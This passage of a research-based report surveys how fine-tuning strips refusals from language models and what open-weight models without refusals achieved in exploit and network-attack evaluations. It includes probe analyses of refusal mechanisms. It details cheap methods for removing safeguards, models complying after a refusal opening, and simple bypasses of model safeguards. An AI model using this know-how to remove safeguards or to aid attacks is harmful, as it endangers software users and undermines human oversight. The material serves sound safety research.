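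The researchers tested knowledge with CyberMetric, a set of 10,000 cybersecurity questions. To test safety, they used a list of ten common weaknesses in language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. They scored each weakness from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). The table shows the scores for prompt injection, in which hostile instructions in a model's input make it misbehave.

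| Model | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Prompt-injection safety before | Prompt-injection safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 4.8% | 19.2% | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 88.9% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.1% | 66.1% | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0% | 50.8% | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 88.5% | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.3% | 59.8% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
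| Llama 2 70B | 66.1% | 74.8% | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Knowledge rose by an average of 14 percentage points, but safety fell for every model in every category. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most knowledge and lost the most protection against prompt injection. Phi 3 Mini, the smallest model, kept the most protection, but its score still fell by more than half.

These prompt injection scores measure refusals only approximately, because a prompt injection differs from a direct request for attack code. The category that ElZemity and colleagues call "data and model poisoning" is a closer match, because its tests covered illegal activity, toxic content and personal safety. In that category, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.93 to 0.20, and Llama 2 70B's fell from 0.90 to 0.22.

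A penetration tester may want a model that refuses less, which is why OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber that way. But a malware analyst doesn't want a model that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in the file. A security team that fine-tunes away annoying refusals could also make the model easier for attackers to manipulate.

The study's training data mixed harmless security material with deliberately malicious samples, which the paper describes as written in benign pseudocode (an outline of a program that a computer cannot run). The experiment therefore falls somewhere between legitimate security training and training meant to remove refusals. ElZemity and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results how much each part contributed to the decline, so the study does not show that ordinary defensive material caused it.

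The knowledge gains are also uncertain for two models. Phi 3 Mini scored 4.8% before training, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to give answers in a form the researchers could score. Some of its improvement may come from learning the format. Llama 3 8B's score before training on an 80-question version of the test is 38.75% in the paper's table but appears to be 81.25% in the text. It scored 82.5% afterwards, so its gain was either 43.75 or 1.25 percentage points.

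Evidence from medicine suggests that training a model for a profession does not have to weaken its safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) assessed medical models for controlling care robots. Medical training made the UltraMedical models consistently safer but made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. Its effect on MedGemma depended on the model's size. Overall, medical training brought no significant safety benefit. Developers who want a specialised model to keep its refusals have to plan for that and test the finished model.

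### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on general instructions, such as requests for a summary or an explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of highly harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one dataset and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rose from less than 1% to between 12% and 19%. Malware was among the categories in which refusals consistently weakened more than in others.

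These losses are much smaller than those from a hundred harmful examples, but later work found larger losses. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. They counted a version's refusals as weakened if it complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the model it was made from, and 84 versions met that threshold.

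The type of data made a large difference. For seven of the models, the researchers produced 21 fine-tuned versions with each of five sets of data:

| Harmless training data | Versions with weaker refusals | Median rise in compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, first set | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| General instructions, second set | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
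| School mathematics problems | 3 of 21 | Little change in most models |
| Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | Little change |

The programming result is the most relevant to coding assistants because a company could weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary programming tasks, without including a single harmful request. Fine-tuning on mathematics was mostly safe, but it raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points in all three of its versions. Developers therefore cannot use the subject of the fine-tuning data to judge whether a model is still safe.

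In one example from the study, Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on general instructions, it began to lay out a plan, although nothing in the training data concerned robbery. When trained on mathematics problems instead, it still refused.

In the most extreme cases, fine-tuning accidentally removed almost as many refusals as deliberate training does. Fine-tuning one version of Ministral 8B for a harmless purpose raised its compliance with harmful requests from 24.3% to 91.7%. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B, more extensive training that adjusted all the weights raised compliance from 0.7% to 84.4%.

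*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning weakens refusals simply by damaging the model as a whole. Training a small multilingual model on instructions raised its measured rate of harmful answers in Korean by 14.1 points. Random changes to the weights, as large as those from the training, produced no detectable rise. Training the model to summarise news articles made it better at summarising but still raised that rate by 4.5 points. A developer who checks only whether the model has improved at its new task could easily miss the change.

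*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that a small Llama model was much less harmful after training on answers it had written itself than after training on people's answers to the same questions. Most of the loss of safety therefore seems to come from learning new answers, or a new style of answering, rather than from the process of fine-tuning alone.

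### How much safety scores vary

The accidental loss of refusals varies between training runs, so a single percentage is less precise than it looks. Fine-tuning involves some chance, for example in the order of the training examples, which is set by a number called the random seed. Fraser and colleagues repeated the same training with five different seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. After four passes through the same data, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

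A single model's scores can vary between runs of the same test because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times on one model at an ordinary temperature, the scores differed enough to affect how a researcher might interpret them. Scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

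Cao and colleagues removed this source of randomness by having each model always choose its most likely next word, but training still introduced variation. Versions of the same model trained on the same data with different seeds typically differed by 5 points in how often they complied with harmful requests, and in one case by 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and data, training with one seed weakened refusals by the study's standard and training with another did not. A company that trains and tests only one version could therefore miss a problem that another seed would have revealed.

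Scores also depend on which automated judge is used. TamperBench reports that, after malicious tampering, the ordinary Llama 3 8B averaged 0.85 with one judge and 0.76 with another. The two judges broadly agreed on how the models compared, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

This variation is too small to cast doubt on the evidence that deliberate fine-tuning removes refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 87-point rise after ten harmful examples is more than three times the largest difference Cao and colleagues found between seeds. But the variation does undermine claims that one harmless dataset is a few points safer than another, unless the researchers repeated the training.

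TamperBench takes the most harmful result from 40 attempts, which suits deliberate attacks because an attacker can do the same. It suits accidental loss of refusals less well, because a developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data is not searching for the most harmful version. TamperBench's figures for harmless training therefore show what could happen rather than what usually does.

Fraser and colleagues describe their two open models as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to the base versions. If they used base models, part of the apparent loss of safety could come from the models learning to answer questions at all. Their finding that scores vary would still hold.

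Fine-tuning does not always make a hosted model less safe. When Fraser and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on harmless data, its harmfulness score fell. They suspect OpenAI had added protections to its fine-tuning service, and a safety check in the training log is consistent with this. Outsiders cannot tell whether the training itself made the model safer or OpenAI's protections offset a loss of safety.

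### What "cheap" covers

The reported costs cover different things. Qi and colleagues' $0.20 paid only for training on OpenAI's service, while Lermen and colleagues' $200 also covered producing the examples. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50 in computing costs. None of these figures includes the researchers' time.

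*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues for limiting access to the most capable models, partly because removing safety training takes "a few hundred dollars of compute", a figure based on experiments from 2023 and 2024. The figure is too high for the models in those experiments, since later work was far cheaper, but it may be too low for today's largest open models, which are many times bigger.

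Failed attempts add to the cost, but 40 tries at $2.50 each would still come to only $100. Recognising which attempt worked is harder, because the most compliant version may also have lost much of its knowledge. Hossain and colleagues could check this with a ready-made set of tests, but someone without one might settle for a model that agrees to all requests and carries them out badly.

Nearly every experiment used few examples. Qi and colleagues needed ten for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dombrowski and colleagues used 51, and Hossain and colleagues used 64 for their larger models. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which 340 examples removed the safeguards of GPT-4, a more capable hosted model. Such small sets can change whether a model answers, but they can't teach it much about software. The model must already have nearly all the knowledge it uses in its answers, so removing refusals doesn't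 turn a weak model into a capable one.

Skill is a more substantial barrier, but only for the first person to remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. ElZemity and colleagues point out that once someone shares a modified model online, inexperienced attackers can use it too.

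Running the model afterwards can cost far more than removing its refusals. Lermen and colleagues say a 70-billion-parameter model needs 35 to 80 gigabytes of memory, depending on how far the user compresses it, so one powerful chip can be enough. The largest open models need much more memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes as a download, according to Forkast. It uses only part of its network for each word, which saves computation, but the whole model must be in memory to run at full speed.

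NVIDIA lists its H100 and H200 data-centre chips as the supported hardware for Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the series. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 20 of them just to hold Kimi K3 in its published form. People can rent such machines by the hour or compress the model, but an attack may take many attempts, and they would pay for every hour. Fine-tuning a model also generally takes more memory than running it, so the $2.50 price for a model one-fortieth the size is a poor guide to the cost of the same job on Kimi K3.

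Removing refusals from a small or medium-sized model is cheap, and an individual can afford to run the modified model. Most individuals cannot afford the hardware needed to modify or run the largest models, but a company or a well-funded criminal group can.

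## What fine-tuning changes inside a code model

Training that removes refusals with so few examples must mostly change how a model uses abilities it already has. Tian and colleagues looked for that change inside three models that can write code, one specialised for it. They fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested it on 198 harmful security requests and 164 ordinary programming tasks.

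| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled before | Harmful requests fulfilled after | Programming tasks solved before | Programming tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.1% | 98.5% | 67.7% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 97.0% | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8% | 97.5% | 37.2% | 30.5% |

Refusals almost disappeared, while each model solved only 8 to 11 fewer programming tasks. Those tasks ask for short, harmless functions, so they only indirectly test what the models know about attacks. The compliance scoring was also lenient. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 without the code being run, and a 3 counted as compliance even though it could mean an answer that engaged with the request without causing clearly severe harm. Some models also refused few requests to begin with. Before any harmful training, Llama 3.2 3B fulfilled 82% of the requests in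 another malicious-code collection.

### Reading harmfulness from a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

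Here the *h* values are the activations, and the probe learns the *w* values and *b* from labelled examples without changing the model. Because the probe can only weight the activations and add them up, it succeeds only when they already encode the distinction in a fairly simple form.

Tian and colleagues trained probes on 300 harmful and 300 harmless security requests, always testing them on requests left out of training. They reported the AUC, which is the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the probe scores the harmful request higher. If three harmful requests score 9, 8 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 2 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

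After fine-tuning, all three models fulfilled nearly every harmful request, but the activations in their later layers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUC for this separation stayed above 0.97, close to its level before the training. This rules out the simplest explanation for the lost refusals, that fine-tuning erased the distinction.

### Why a readable signal is not a working safeguard

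The result does not show that the original safety mechanism survived, because Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of a model, and a new probe could score well even if fine-tuning had rearranged the information. Their measurements suggest that fine-tuning did rearrange it. Across five models, the direction in the activations that best marked harmfulness turned by an average of 54 degrees, where 0 would mean no change and 90 would mean the old and new directions had nothing in common.

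A high AUC is also possible without any safety training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three base models without it. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the safety-trained versions. A classifier based only on which words a prompt contained reached about 0.84. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a probe separated the two kinds of request perfectly in the code model Codestral-Mamba-7B, even though the model rarely refused anything.

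Probes also can't show whether a model uses the information they detect. Cao and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a request was longer than most others of its kind. These worked well too, with an AUC of about 0.9, but that doesn't show that the models refuse requests because of their length.

### The step between the request and the answer

A stricter test is to train a probe once, on the original model, and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Cao and colleagues did this with the 138 versions they had fine-tuned on harmless data. They took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token after the request, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

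*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already found that these positions carry different information. When a model went on to accept a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations just before the answer resembled those for requests it accepted.

Cao and colleagues measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two groups were:

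separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / typical spread of scores

Measured at the end of the request, every fine-tuned version kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including one that fulfilled 92% of harmful requests. Measured just before the answer, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. With its original cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened versions just before the answer, but never more than 3% at the end of the request.

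Any fine-tuning on answers affects how they begin, so some change just before the answer is normal. The probe for length also lost separation there, keeping 58% of it in versions with weakened refusals and 72% in the rest. But the harmfulness reading followed the loss of refusals much more closely, including for individual requests. After one fine-tuning run, Llama 3.1 8B listed tools for harvesting email addresses but still refused to explain how to steal personal information. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the reading just before the answer had fallen from 0.65 to 0.01 for the first request and stayed close to 1 for the second.

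This is good evidence of where the change appears but not of what causes it, because Cao and colleagues did not test whether restoring the signal would restore refusals. Their near-perfect readings at the end of the request also depended partly on the requests they chose. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and the weakened versions kept a median of 84% of the separation.

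Harmful fine-tuning produces a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues applied unchanged probes to six models that had been trained on 100 harmful examples. The AUC ranged from 0.75 to nearly 1, but the original cut-off was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of 72 tests. The earlier example shows how the AUC can stay high while the cut-off fails. Subtracting 5 from all six scores keeps them in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.89, but a cut-off of 5 now catches none of the three harmful requests, where it used to catch two.

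Zhao and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the harmfulness signal at the end of the request, whereas Tian and colleagues found that the signal's direction rotated substantially. These results may also seem to conflict only because the two studies read activations at different positions. Tian and colleagues read them at the end of the whole prompt, which probably includes the formatting tokens and so falls where Cao and colleagues saw the change.

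If safety training mainly teaches a model to refuse requests it can already recognise as harmful, fine-tuning can undo that training by weakening the link between recognition and refusal, without changing what the model knows. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) supports this account of safety training. It compares 18 base models with their finished versions. Training after the base stage did not consistently make harmfulness easier to detect inside the model, but in all 18 pairs it strengthened the computations that favour refusal words when a request is harmful. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of this effect, up from 23% in the base models.

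### General harmful examples and malicious code

Tian and colleagues also tested whether the harmful examples need to involve code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on three sets of 300 examples, two about security and one covering harmful requests in general. Each set made the model refuse fewer malicious-code requests, and the general set had the largest effect on all three tests, raising compliance from 8% to 98%, from 31% to 92% and from 26% to 97%.

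The result shows that offensive code is not needed to remove a code model's refusals, so a company that offers fine-tuning would not protect its model's refusals of exploit and malware requests by checking customers' data for such code. The result is much weaker evidence that general examples are more effective than offensive ones, because it comes from one model and one set of general examples. The general and offensive sets may also have differed in other ways, such as how fully the answers complied.

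*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the spread from one subject to another. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers disabled the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, about one in every 100,000 to 200,000. This sharply reduced harmful answers and left most other abilities largely intact. Disabling weights identified using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. If producing harmful answers depends partly on shared weights, training on one kind of harm could plausibly make others more likely.

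The models with disabled weights could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. Further training on harmful examples brought back most of the harmful answers, though some only looked useful and lacked substance. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training adds a "refusal gate" and leaves the underlying abilities in place. But they also found that the weights responsible for harmful answers were easier to separate from the rest in safety-trained models, so the training does reorganise the model somewhat, even if the refusals are easy to remove.

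### Refusals that turn into compliance

A model can start to refuse and then help anyway. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one of the security datasets, gave it 110 harmful requests, and estimated how likely it was to begin each answer with a refusal.

| Estimated probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Answers that began as refusals and then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
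| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even in the cases where a refusal had seemed most likely, 22 of 32 answers went on to give harmful content. A test that only checked for phrases such as "I can't help" would have counted those 22 answers as refusals.

These results bear on an influential 2024 paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, in which Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its word probabilities differed much more from its base model's at the start of an answer than later on. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers began its answers with a refusal, that fell to between 2% and 16%, depending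 on the refusal's wording, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

They suggested that models learn this shortcut because little in safety training requires more. People who write example answers don't normally start helping with a crime and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once is never penalised for what it would have written later. Harmful fine-tuning changed the opening words most, which would explain why so little training is enough to remove refusals.

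Tian and colleagues' results support only part of this account. Training on the general set of harmful examples cut the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would open with a refusal from 0.86 to 0.05, and four other models showed similar falls, as the account predicts. After training on the security set, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still usually opened with a refusal but most often complied anyway. This fits the claim that safety training does little to protect the later part of an answer, but it conflicts with the idea that a refusal at the start is enough to keep the rest safe. Harmful fine-tuning must also have changed what follows the opening. The two measurements used different requests, so they can't show exactly how much the choice of training data mattered.

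The weakness persisted in newer models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, rarely returned to refusing once a harmful answer had begun. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing further into the answer, but after 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time. Yet the models' activations still showed that the text was harmful, which matches the probe results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the safety examples in a different order made their effect about three times as strong over the whole answer, so the weakness comes at least partly from the training method.

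After harmful fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues' five models fully refused an average of 59% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 4%, while fulfilling nearly all the harmful requests. This result is harder to explain than their others and needs confirming, but it suggests that the models kept the ability to refuse and that fine-tuning disrupted the link between harmful requests and refusals.

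### One direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave another explanation for why refusals are fragile. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended on a single direction in the activations, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers the model computes internally. Removing that direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

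Tian and colleagues found a similar dependence in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Weakening refusal-related activity raised compliance from about 10% to 63% on 30 harmful requests. The sample is small, but this is more direct evidence than a probe can give because the researchers changed the activity itself. The result shows that the activity affects refusals, but not that fine-tuning removes them in the same way.

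Zhao and colleagues later showed that the direction for refusal is separate from the model's judgement of harm. When they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but strengthening the refusal direction generally did not. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds and refusing because the model lacks the ability to do the task, have distinct directions with a shared core.

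Tian and colleagues also looked for the change in individual neurons, the units that produce the activations. In each model, they selected between 1,498 and 4,524 neurons associated with harmful requests and found that 44% to 55% were less active after harmful fine-tuning. They describe this as extensive suppression, but it adds little evidence because about half the neurons would also have become less active if fine-tuning had changed them at random.

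The single-direction account describes which internal activity refusal depends on, and the first-words account describes where in the answer safety training has most of its effect, so the two are compatible. Weng and colleagues found that the computations favouring refusal were strongest just before the answer began, which helps connect the two accounts. In six models that reason before answering, these computations stayed weak throughout the reasoning and rose sharply at the start of the answer. The probe results support the view that recognising harm and refusing are separate, but they do not show that refusal depends on only one direction.

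### Whether the results apply to larger models

Tian and colleagues measured the internals of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their findings about general examples and broken-off refusals each come from a single 7-billion-parameter model. Kimi K3 is 350 times the size of the largest model they tested. Further training can also remove refusals from larger models, as OpenAI showed by turning GPT-5.6 Sol into GPT-5.6-Cyber, but it is much less certain that the same internal changes are responsible.

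Studies of somewhat larger models had similar results. Cao and colleagues found their pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, though its strength varied. Under the same training, Qwen3-32B kept more of the harmfulness signal just before the answer than Qwen3-8B did, and its compliance rose less. One family of models is not enough to show that larger models are better protected, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that larger models were more vulnerable to attacks in most open-weight families.

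An effect that appears in large models can also be absent from small ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined a different side effect of fine-tuning, where a model trained on insecure code starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. This happened consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that most studies of safety and model size compare only two to five sizes or mix different model families, and that many stop at 70 billion parameters.

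The finding that recognising harm is separate from refusing is the most likely to hold for larger models, because several groups have observed it in different model families with different methods. The finding that general harmful examples work better than security-specific ones is the least certain, because a different choice of examples might reverse it even in the same model.

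## What models without refusals can do, and what misuse has been seen

Removing refusals changes which requests a model answers far more than it changes the model's ability, as the comparison of GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol suggested. The danger of a model without refusals therefore depends mainly on what it could do before they were removed. Researchers measure that ability either by training a model for attack work, to see how good it can become, or by testing the released version on exploits and simulated networks.

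### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it for attack work to account for attackers who might do the same. Developers had usually judged the risk of an open release by how often the published version refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this measure ignores attackers who alter the model.

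The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. One altered version refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The researchers trained another version for security work on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They tested it on professional-level challenges held back from training and on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

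The practice raised the model's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. In the simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints from the researchers.

Removing refusals from gpt-oss made no real difference to its security results because the original model had never refused the security tasks. On one biology test with written answers, however, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human experts' baseline of 20%.

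Most of the model's failures in the security tests came from general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Retrying would have helped only slowly, since Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws can tolerate that many failures, but on a live network they would probably attract attention.

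These results helped OpenAI decide to publish gpt-oss. The company rated o3 below its High level for cybersecurity, and o3 refused only 0.7% of the time on these tests. An attacker who downloaded gpt-oss would therefore gain little that OpenAI's customers could not already get. That argument was reasonable in August 2025, but OpenAI was assessing its own product, the training set contained no real zero-day flaws, and a determined attacker might have built better tools around the model than the simple ones in the study.

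The argument depends on comparing a new model with those already available, and Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone. A series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release seemed to matter. If ten releases in a row each added 10% to what attackers could do, the total would rise to about 2.6 times its starting level.

The study has little bearing on later models because its main finding was that gpt-oss lacked ability, and newer models have much more. Six months after the study, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High. The study also leaves open whether extra training can add much security skill. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. On its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, the company says later training alone more than doubled the model's results on exploitation tests.

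Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so some improvement was intended. Z.ai also had the staff and equipment of a leading developer, so its success doesn't show that a criminal group could do the same with a downloaded model.

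### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They used the version Moonshot served, with its safeguards in place. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that those safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or attack a network. The results are therefore a fair guide to what a copy without refusals could have done on the same tasks.

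One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 kinds of progress on each flaw. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target.

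The other test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step route from the model's starting point to its goal. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
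| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 could score 32.2% without completing any exploits because the test rewards partial progress. A skilled attacker might be able to finish some of those partial exploits, but a beginner probably could not.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps of the attack take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

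Kimi K3 finished the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. One success in ten is a very imprecise measurement. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10%, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

But this assumes that nobody notices the failures. The Last Ones had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also guaranteed a route through the network, which a real company may not have, and gave the model initial access. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone has given it access and told it to. The conclusion is limited to such systems, but many small businesses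 have them.

The comparison also makes the closed models look more useful to an ordinary attacker than they are. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public can't do. Someone who wanted an exploit in July might have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a far more capable hosted model that refused.

Kimi K3 may have been weaker at security than at other work because it was trained on another model's answers, according to The Decoder. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable, which would contain little about exploits because Anthropic blocks advanced attack requests. If this is right, the refusals of hosted models also slow the spread of attack skills to open ones. The test results fit this explanation but don't confirm it, since Moonshot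 would have gotten the same results by putting more effort into other subjects. GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can also train these skills directly.

### Open models since August 2026

Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable that it delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks while it worked on safety and security controls. Axios reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked below both on ExploitBench.

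Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested GLM-5.3, and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple methods got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its safeguards are better. However, CAISI had separately assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

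The most concrete evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 built a working attack on each of six Firefox releases from September and October. Each attack could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Computing cost about $1,000 per release, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

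This result is more realistic than success in a simulated network because Firefox is current software with its normal protections. However, the model worked from fixes that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users, so it didn't have to discover every flaw itself. The attacks on the most recent releases also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed in late October. The $1,000 price excludes preparation, which brought total spending on the Firefox work above $100,000. The model had no success against Chrome after similar spending.

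Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's offensive ability. According to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was still the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges.

The new ranges address some of the objections to The Last Ones. One, Doing Life, is a small company network with up-to-date machines and real-time antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one attempt is too small to rank the models. Both got past some ordinary defences, but neither finished the hardest range.

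*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. UK AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but it ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi refused nothing.

### How far open models lag behind

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They take an open model's score, find the closed model that reached a similar score earlier, and count the time between the two releases.

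UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used this method in July 2026. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer network attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from only a few test networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of the lag based on GLM-5.3. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives one for the older GLM-5, based on how long human experts take to do the tasks given to the model.

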